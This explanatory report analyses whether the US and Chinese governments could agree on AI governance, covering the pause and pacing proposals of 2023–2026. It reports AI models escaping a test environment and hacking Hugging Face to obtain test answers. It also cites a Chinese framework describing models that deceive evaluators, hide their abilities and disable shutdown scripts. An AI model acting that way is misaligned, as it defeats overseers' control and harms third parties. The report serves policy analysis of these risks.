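# Prospects for US–China agreements on AI governance when both governments reject a pause in development

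## What is a pause in AI development, and who has asked for one?

The United States and China lead the world in building artificial intelligence (AI). Both governments say advanced AI needs rules but have rejected calls to slow its development. Campaigners and academics made the first prominent call in 2023. By September 2026, the heads of several leading American AI companies were making a version of it too.

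In this debate, a pause means a halt to building more capable AI models, either for a set time or until certain conditions hold. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Both are development limits, meaning any rule that restricts how fast, large or capable new models may become, and a pause is the strictest kind.

### Frontier models, compute and recursive self-improvement

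A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that the 2023 pause proposal used as its ceiling, stopped being a frontier model long ago. The main American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance.

Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run models. Ideas and code cross borders easily, but only a handful of manufacturers make the chips. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) attributes the American lead over Chinese laboratories mainly to better access to compute, and argues that nobody could enforce a pause without controlling the chip supply chain.

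Most of the recent alarm is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Each generation could arrive sooner than the last, with people checking less of the work. If one model's aims were flawed, so that it behaved in ways its developers did not intend (researchers call this misalignment), the flaw could pass to its successors and grow.

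The fullest public evidence comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. In it, the company disclosed that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also gives each new model the same exercise, which is to take a program that trains a small AI model and make it run as fast as possible. Claude's average speed-up rose from threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. People still set the goal and the measure of success, and Anthropic cautions against treating the speed-up as a real-world gain in training speed. The company also found Claude much weaker at choosing which problems to work on.

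The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reviewed the evidence and found good support for the trend towards automated research, but much less evidence on how much automation would speed up AI progress overall. Full automation might only sustain the present rate of improvement, for instance if useful training data ran short. IFP cites leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic who expect full automation by 2028. It also cites a simple forecast by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which AI handles over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

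### From a six-month pause to "pacing"

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the first widely signed call for a pause, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), on 22 March 2023. The letter asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. They also called for new regulators, official tracking of large pools of compute, and liability for harm. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research and products already on the market could continue. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures. MIT Technology Review's *What’s changed since the “pause AI” letter six months ago?*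 (2023) named Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio among the signatories.

The pause did not happen. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since argued that it would have achieved little because nobody could say what to do with the extra time, although the signatories had proposed using it to write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. He argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive, act on their own or mount cyberattacks, so researchers had almost nothing to study.

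The institute's second call, the Statement on Superintelligence, went further. It was released on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its single sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) lists signatories including Hinton, Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon, the former national security adviser Susan Rice and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The institute has since counted 134,015 signatures.

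Supporters describe the demand in different ways. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, presented it as a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause called for in 2023. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The demand doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition or judge whether the conditions had been met, though in practice only governments could enforce it.

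Anthropic's June 2026 report marked a change in who was asking. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote it for the company, with no outside signatories. They argued that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Anthropic expected to use that option if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It set out what a credible pause would need:

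- several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, stopping under the same conditions
- a way for each to confirm that the others had stopped
- agreement on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

The report contained no specific demand on governments. Anthropic instead offered to bring policymakers, researchers and competitors together to work on the problem. Goldstein noted that the word "China" does not appear in the report, although a pause across several countries would have very little effect without Chinese laboratories.

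### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Seven weeks later, on 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that two of its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools for developers, during an internal evaluation. OpenAI called the event unprecedented (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). One model was newly released and the other was an internal research prototype. They escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the tests.

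OpenAI shut the prototype down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. Altman had been a leading advocate of fast development, but now said that the world might have to pace it. The direct damage was small, but it worried researchers that the models had attacked a target nobody had assigned to them and had worked together to do it. IFP notes that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less complex incidents.

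### The employees' petition

On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, employees of the frontier companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* with 1,224 signatures, and a few days later Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause, and that the companies wanted the option of slowing later with a third party's support.

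Amodei and several Anthropic co-founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the text. According to a first-day count reproduced by thezvi, 546 people at Anthropic had signed, roughly a tenth of its staff, compared with about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. xAI was absent. Dean Ball, an OpenAI signatory, suggested that the United States and China would be enough to begin with, since other countries would follow. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the wording was far too mild for a danger that many experts consider existential.

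The petition's vagueness helped it attract signatures but left "pacing" without a settled meaning. IFP has proposed a definition in which analysts would first identify which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would then have incentives to move compute and staff from that work to safety research or to spreading existing AI. Under this definition, AI could still improve much faster than it does today, so pacing is very different from a six-month halt.

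Some politicians wanted AI companies to act without waiting for Washington. A letter dated 4 September on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) urged all frontier laboratories to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" with independent checks.

### Amodei's three steps

The most detailed proposal came on 12 September, days after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned over the risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and gave two reasons for a change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei accepted that it had done little harm, but feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of equally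 misaligned agents could seize control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a personal forecast, and the incident shows that agents can misbehave, but not how quickly their capabilities will grow. Amodei thought even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

In Amodei's first step, each frontier company would embed a team of outside evaluators, such as METR's, and give them the kind of access its own employees have. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) lists desks, badges, company computers, direct access to staff, and the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Bank regulators sometimes station supervisors inside banks in the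 same way. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Infobae points out that letting outsiders observe a company does not slow its development, but the evaluators could confirm whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need a waiver from the US government, because competitors that agree to hold back risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei also favours regulation that binds every American frontier company, including any that refuse to cooperate.

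The third step is global coordination. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One option is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compares to the SALT agreements that capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles and regards as barely achievable. Amodei insists that China must not overtake the United States and its allies during a slowdown. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the essay therefore also backs tighter restrictions on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy.

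Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expressed support. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a sequel published in November, turned to principles for legislation.

### Do the calls serve the companies?

Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June 2026, three days before it published its report *When AI builds itself*. It had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) links the report to the listing. It argues that a reputation for safety sets Anthropic apart from its rivals, and that the figures the company offers as a warning also help promote its technical lead to investors. Five days after the report, Anthropic released two new frontier models. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, says in Scientific American's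 *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that the report was not "a genuine call to slow down".

Other critics worry less about the listing than about who gains from the rules. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that established firms can absorb the cost of regulation while new companies cannot. Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company leading the race is proposing how to run it.

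Those who made the calls reject this suspicion. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), a programmer who signed the petition, vouches for the sincerity of acquaintances who also signed. Amodei has pressed for regulation since at least 2023, well before any listing, and has answered critics by listing decisions that cost Anthropic money, including delaying a powerful model and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger behind thezvi accepts that these costs were real but also reports an opposing list from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. That list includes $500 billion in compute deals and Anthropic's retreat from an earlier commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk.

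The timing is weak evidence of bad faith. Telling investors that the product may cause a catastrophe is unlikely to raise the share price, and Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reported that the September essay might lead Anthropic's underwriters to lower the valuation or postpone the sale. Altman said the same weekend that safety concerns made it a bad time for OpenAI to go public. The argument about who gains is harder to dismiss, since it holds even if everyone involved is sincere. It is especially persuasive in China, because the proposal came from an American company that wants China to have fewer chips.

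Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump refused a slowdown and the Chinese side dismissed Amodei's plan as a "Cold War playbook".

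## What have the American and Chinese governments refused, and on what grounds?

The two governments have not refused the same thing. Trump has openly and repeatedly rejected a slowdown. When reporters asked China's Foreign Ministry about one in September 2026, its spokesperson criticised talk of threats but did not say how fast AI should develop. The phrase "Cold War playbook" came from the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, not from the Chinese government.

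A refusal can also be absolute or conditional, and only a conditional one leaves room for negotiation. A government that refuses absolutely would keep developing AI at full speed whatever its rival did, while one that refuses conditionally would accept a limit if its rival accepted the same limit and it could check that the rival was complying.

### Trump's statements from September to November

Trump first responded on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared. He told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and that "negative forces" were exaggerating risks that might never occur, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. He also said the authorities "can put guardrails" on new technologies.

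Trump's social media posts the next day were much harsher. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes him calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. He wrote that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. But he claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies in a post reprinted in The Western Journal's *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social* (2026).

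The administration had already used some of that power. According to Fudan University, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by temporarily withdrawing both models from all customers. The order restricted access to finished models but did not stop Anthropic from building new ones.

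In a speech to the United Nations on 22 September, Trump said that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI and would "encourage it, not rein it in", according to a passage reprinted in RedState's *Trump* (2026). In the same passage, he said that the Justice Department would watch AI closely and that law enforcement could rein it in if necessary. He also announced that the US government would now call AI "super intelligence", or SI.

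Two days later Trump hosted President Xi Jinping at the White House, where the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. But on 29 September Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. According to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, his reason was that cooperation would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. This refusal was broader than rejecting a slowdown, because it covered joint governance in general.

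Trump's tone softened in early November, when Reuters reported him saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he spoke in Shenzhen at a summit of APEC, the group of Pacific Rim economies. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (superintelligence). Bloomberg's version has "robust" instead of "globalist". Only the "globalist" wording would leave room for him to accept strong rules at home. Trump also said in Shenzhen that SI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

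Throughout these weeks Trump opposed both a slowdown and international control. His position on domestic guardrails kept changing.

### What the Chinese Foreign Ministry said

*外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (Wu and Cao, 2026), a Chinese-language report for the state news agency Xinhua, describes an exchange on 14 September between a reporter and Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson. The reporter asked about the call by Amodei, Altman and Musk to slow frontier development, and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American national security. Guo replied that AI concerned the well-being of all humanity and that everyone should promote its open and inclusive development. He said that spreading "threat narratives", confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global governance and serve nobody's interests. He didn't mention the speed of development.

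Xinhua's English report, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), added to the confusion by translating the Chinese phrase for "spreading threat narratives" as "fear-mongering". This makes Guo seem to dismiss fears about AI itself, as Trump does. The Chinese phrase could refer either to claims that AI is dangerous or to claims that China is.

Guo's answer the next day makes the second reading more likely. A reporter asked what the ministry thought of the slowdown calls and of the risk that someone might use AI to make biological weapons. According to Xinhua's fuller report in Chinese, *外交部：人工智能发展和治理需要践行真正的多边主义* (2026), Guo said that the faster AI advanced, the more promptly governments needed to improve their safeguards against losing control of it. Guo also said that China took the risks seriously and that its authorities had published a new AI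 Safety Governance Framework the day before. Guo answered the question about biological weapons with only a general commitment to prevent misuse. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), Guo added that no single country or company could develop effective solutions alone, and that the UN should be the main channel for global governance.

Guo therefore had two chances to reject or support a slowdown and did neither. He did reject the threat narrative and the idea that one country or company could settle the matter alone. The *Global Times* nevertheless ran his first answer, in *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*, under a headline describing it as a response to "calls to slow AI development", and many readers will have taken it as a rejection of those calls.

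On 14 September, Trump posted that Xi had "just announced" that China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI", according to NDTV's *"SICK Conspiracy": Trump Rejects "Hoax" Warnings AI Could End Humanity*. Trump may have been thinking of Guo's reply, but Guo had said nothing so strong, and Xinhua's reports of the briefing do not mention an announcement by Xi. At the White House ten days after Trump's post, Xi said that the two countries must keep AI "always under human control", according to LBC's *China's AI warning to Trump*. Xi was calling for safety, but he didn't commit China to any particular pace of development.

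After the summit, a foreign reporter asked whether China was changing its position, since the new dialogue seemed closer to the narrow approach that Washington preferred. China Review News Agency's *中方：願同美方開展人工智能等領域對話溝通* reports Guo's reply of 28 September, in which he repeated that the UN should be the main channel but said China was also willing to keep talking to the United States through the new dialogue. He said China wanted a relationship based on respect, fairness and reciprocity.

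### Chinese ministers, state media and scholars

Other Chinese commentary was more hostile, but much of it was unofficial.

Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, who runs China's main civilian intelligence agency, was the most senior official to write about AI that weekend. In an essay published on 13 September, Chen warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacks, putting China's critical infrastructure at risk, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). NDTV adds that Chen named models from Anthropic and OpenAI and called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition". Neither outlet quotes Chen on a slowdown. Fear of American models could lead China to want limits on them or to build equally powerful ones.

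The Commerce Ministry's complaint, also official, came before Amodei's essay. On 8 September three American security agencies had accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs to copy some of its abilities. The ministry called the accusation groundless and said the United States wanted to monopolize the AI industry. The Korean analysis *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가*, published by OhmyNews, reports that the ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to pressure Chinese companies. In the same statement, the ministry offered constructive talks on equal terms.

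The *Global Times* attacked Amodei twice, on 13 and 15 September. The first article accused him of hiding measures to contain China behind talk of shared safety. The second, summarised in Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争*, described the essay as an attempt to protect a technological monopoly. Yuyuan Tantian, a state media account on social media, also criticised Anthropic before the summit but left more room for negotiation. It said that any line "must be drawn jointly by all participating parties", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*. State media often indicate what the leadership thinks, but their editorials don't commit the government to anything.

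The Chinese scholars cited here speak only for themselves. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lianhe Zaobao that the two countries agree on the need for safety but disagree about how it relates to development and who writes the rules. The Fudan University analysis, written in June, is more pessimistic, arguing that no major power will choose to restrain itself because each treats fast AI progress as a core security interest. Of the Chinese commentary cited, this comes closest to an argument against slowing down as such.

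### Do the American reasons hold up?

The administration and its allies mainly argue that a slowdown would let China win the AI race. House Speaker Mike Johnson made this case against a moratorium on 28 September. The argument is good against the United States slowing down alone but much weaker against a limit that both countries keep, because the United States would still be ahead. China might cheat, and compliance would be difficult to check, but Trump did not give that as his reason for refusing to work with Xi.

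Trump also says that the United States leads China "by a lot". If so, it has more room to slow down than any other country. Amodei would have the country slow down only as much as that lead allows, according to OhmyNews.

The size of the lead depends on the measure. RedState compares at least 4,767 American data centres with 376 Chinese ones, but this counts a small server hall the same as a giant AI complex. KPBS reports that Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable. OhmyNews cites figures from OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models. In the week to 6 September, Chinese models handled about half of the text processed there, and they had been ahead of American models for 19 weeks. Those figures reflect price and popularity more than frontier capability, so a country could lead in the most advanced models and still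 lose much of the market. Trump has not explained which of these he means by winning.

Trump's second reason is economic growth. He calls AI and data centres the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History" and told critics not to "kill the Golden Goose". A slowdown would have costs, and AI-related shares fell on the Monday after the executives' calls. Unlike the argument about the race, this one would still apply if China slowed down equally. But it is more persuasive against a long pause than against pacing, because businesses could keep adopting existing models while developers built new ones more slowly. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that Trump has spent millions of dollars on shares in companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. These purchases give him a personal stake in the boom, but they don't make his argument wrong.

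The administration also distrusts AI companies that ask for regulation. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Vice President JD Vance found it a "bit weird" that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them", according to Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026). The *Global Times* is equally suspicious, but because it expects a slowdown to make Anthropic richer.

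The claim that the danger is a hoax would be the most serious obstacle to an agreement, because even a fair limit would have no purpose if there were no danger. But Trump has not acted as though he fully believes the claim. His government cited national security when it restricted Anthropic's models in June, and it asks developers to submit their most capable models for voluntary review before release.

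### Do the Chinese reasons hold up?

China's main complaint is that Amodei's plan would keep it in second place, which is a fair description of the plan. Lianhe Zaobao reports that Amodei expects his proposed controls on chips and distillation to widen the American lead significantly within three to five years. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told NPR that the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation would look like if the United States wants help with safety while restricting China's access to compute. Sun accepts that some of the measures have legitimate security or intellectual property grounds, but he thinks they become competition policy once they are judged by whether they slow China down.

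This objection applies to one American plan, and a different plan might avoid it. OhmyNews concludes that China objects to an American company setting the limit on the pace of AI development, not to the limit itself. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, an opinion article in The Straits Times, similarly argues that Beijing wants an equal say when countries set standards.

An equal seat might not be enough for China to accept a slowdown, because a slowdown would protect the American lead. Suppose Chinese models are six months behind American ones, and both countries agree to halve their rate of progress. The gap in capability stays the same, but China now needs a year to reach the level where the United States stands today. Under a full pause, it would never get there. A ceiling on capability would help China, because American developers would have to stop at the ceiling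 while Chinese developers caught up. Guo did not raise the problem with slowdowns in September, but it would remain even if Washington dropped its chip controls.

China's other objection is that all countries should make the rules together, through the UN. That would give the rules more legitimacy and stop Washington from dictating them. It would also take a long time, and China could use the delay to avoid committing itself. But China does not insist on the UN alone, and Guo said on 28 September that it will also talk to the United States directly.

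### Is either refusal absolute?

Trump's reasons are mostly conditional, but he often states his conclusions as absolute. His fear of falling behind China should disappear if China accepted the same limit and the United States could verify it. His November remark about guardrails fits that reading, since he objected only to rules that would leave the country far behind. But he told the UN that the United States would "only encourage" superintelligence, and said in Shenzhen that it would not allow anyone to stifle it. The strongest evidence for an absolute refusal is his statement of 29 September, when he ruled out working with Xi on governing AI even though he had just met him and agreed to a dialogue.

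American officials could show that their refusal is conditional by saying what China would have to promise and what checks would satisfy them. They could also fund verification research, which would cost little and would not slow any American company. If China offered a matching limit and Washington declined even to discuss it, that would suggest the refusal is absolute. The refusal also reflects the administration's view more than the public's. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September and reported by KSL, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development.

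China's position is harder to judge because nobody has properly tested it. The proposal that reporters put to Guo came from an American company and included measures against China. Trump had already rejected it, so Guo could avoid the question without consequence. China's silence on the pace of AI development could equally mean that it is willing to negotiate or that it plans to keep developing AI as fast as it can while appearing reasonable.

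The clearest test would be a proposal for equal limits with no new chip restrictions attached. Chinese officials could also themselves bring up the speed or scale of AI training in the new dialogue. China's domestic rules would be useful evidence too, especially any cap on the size or capability of Chinese models. Xinhua's summary of the September framework mentions updated risk categories, technical countermeasures and governance measures, but no such cap.

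## How does supporting AI governance differ from accepting limits on development?

AI governance means any rule, institution or shared practice for managing the risks of AI. Most of it leaves developers free to build more capable models as fast as they can, so a government can support much of it and still refuse every limit on development. China promotes global rules but has not said how fast AI should develop. The Trump administration asks American developers to submit their most capable models for review, although it rejects global rules.

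International commitments on AI fall into three groups. A procedural agreement commits governments to talk, warn each other or share methods, without restricting what anyone builds or does with AI. A use limit forbids particular applications, such as making biological weapons, but doesn't restrict development. Only development limits, such as a pause or a cap on the pace of work, restrict the building of new models.

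### What each commitment would cost

The table lists seven possible commitments, starting with the cheapest for a government that wants to keep advancing.

| Commitment | What a government gives up | What the other side would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Shared principles | Almost nothing | Public statements only |
| Warnings and information exchange | Some secrecy about accidents and weaknesses | Whether reports of incidents are prompt, honest and complete |
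| Common testing methods | Some know-how about dangerous capabilities | Whether both sides run the same tests in the same way |
| Use limits | The banned application and any military or commercial value it had | Whether anyone, including state agencies, uses AI for the banned purpose |
| Mandatory testing before release | Full control over release dates, and some revenue | Whether every powerful model takes the tests, and whether the authorities hold back those that fail |
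| Limits on the rate or scale of development | Part of the capability it could have had by a given date | The size of training runs, or how much of the research AI systems do themselves |
| Full pause | All gains from new frontier models while the pause lasts | Whether anyone is training a frontier model anywhere, including at secret sites |

The largest increase in what a country gives up comes between mandatory testing and a limit on the rate or scale of development. A country can test every model before release and still build the most capable model in the world, but accepting a development limit means giving up some capability, which both governments see as a source of military and economic power.

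The order is only approximate. Both countries have already renounced biological weapons by treaty, so they would give up almost nothing by banning AI help with them, whereas a ban on AI-assisted hacking would take a valuable tool from their intelligence agencies. Common testing can also be a bigger concession than it first appears, because a good test for a dangerous capability reveals something about how to produce it.

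Governments can also discuss development limits without accepting any. IFP recommends that Washington use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. The Center for American Progress, another Washington think tank, did not expect the September talks to produce a treaty but urged both sides to start discussing how to moderate the speed of development. Either government could take these procedural steps without slowing any company.

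Development limits take several forms. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as a country or group of countries controlling when developers build AI above a specified level of capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead, would instead cap the compute developers may use in training and enforce the cap by tracking chips. The paper accepts that governments won't adopt the treaty soon and proposes building up to it in stages. A compute cap is easier to define than a capability level, but it controls progress less precisely because better algorithms produce more capable AI with the same compute.

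### Amodei's ranking

Amodei's September essay contains a ranking of possible agreements with authoritarian governments, starting with the most feasible. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* gives the four levels:

1. a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons
2. testing of models before release, possibly through a global standards body
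3. a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement
4. full pacing or a pause, in which governments substantially limit the overall rate of AI development.

The tests at the second level would look for cybersecurity and biological risks and, according to The Indian Express, for misalignment too.

This ranking and the table put the levels they share in the same order: use limits, testing, a speed limit and a pause. Amodei's list starts at a higher level because it has no separate levels for shared principles, warnings or common testing methods, although he has since applauded the incident hotline that the two governments announced in September.

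But Amodei ranks agreements by how hard they would be to reach, while the table ranks them by what a government gives up, and the two rankings can differ. Amodei argues that slowing self-improvement from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice "relatively little strategic advantage". If so, a government would give up fairly little by accepting a speed limit, and the main difficulty would be trusting the other side to keep it. Satellites could count the missiles that the SALT agreements capped, but the New Indian Express points out that a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. A cap on the size of training runs might require a government to give up more than a speed limit would, but be easier to check.

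Amodei may also underestimate what the leading country would lose under a speed limit. If self-improvement compounds, a lead of a few months could grow into a much larger one, and a speed limit would take away that chance. The same limit would reduce the other country's risk of falling hopelessly behind.

### China's domestic rules

China's main binding rules apply to AI services offered to the public. The most important are the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Poe Zhao, an analyst who founded Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express that the Measures apply when a company offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Some companies must complete a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch. After launch they must control content, protect users and label what the AI produces.

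The Measures also regulate training. They set requirements for handling and labelling training data, and regulators can inspect both the data and the algorithms. These requirements do not restrict how large or capable a model becomes.

Zhao identifies a gap in the Measures for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because releasing the parameters may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. By the same logic, a model that a company keeps for its own research would probably fall outside the Measures altogether. This matters for recursive self-improvement, which would happen inside the company. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that Chinese developers were pursuing self-improving AI as they tried to close the gap with American companies.

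The Chinese document that deals most directly with this danger is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which is not binding. TC260, a national standards committee, published it in September under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The preface warns that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and it calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what people can foresee and control.

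The framework also describes models that seize system permissions without authorisation, deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities and refuse instructions. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, and of models that broke into real outside systems to improve their test scores. The second example closely matches the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, though the framework names no company.

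These concerns have grown with each version. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the first framework, in 2024, said future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment's analysis of that version (2025) described China as trying to advance frontier safety without heavy-handed regulation.

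The 2026 text has the same aim. It gives development and safety equal weight but calls promoting innovation the first priority. According to Zhao, developers should check safety during training under the framework, but outside evaluators get no legal right to continuing access. Its list of safety risks includes countries using export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software, an obvious reference to the United States. The framework is good evidence that Chinese regulators take loss of control seriously, but it does not show that they would accept slower development as the remedy.

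China is moving towards firmer rules for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that a policy issued in May by three government bodies requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. A Foreign Ministry official said in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. None of these steps caps development, but a binding standard could eventually give regulators more power over how companies build agents.

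### American testing and the bills before Congress

Federal testing in the United States is officially voluntary. In June, Amodei argued that Trump's executive order on AI should go further and require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The administration later produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes steps similar to embedding outside evaluators in companies. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that a single company backing out would put the public at risk.

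In practice, companies have less choice than the word "voluntary" suggests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It describes a proposed system of compulsory licences as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. The current system can therefore be strict, but it depends on the administration of the day and could end as quickly as it began.

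Congress has not yet put federal testing into law. By early December it had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI: the MONITOR Act, the revised FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Only the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, includes licensing, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues consider the FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive.

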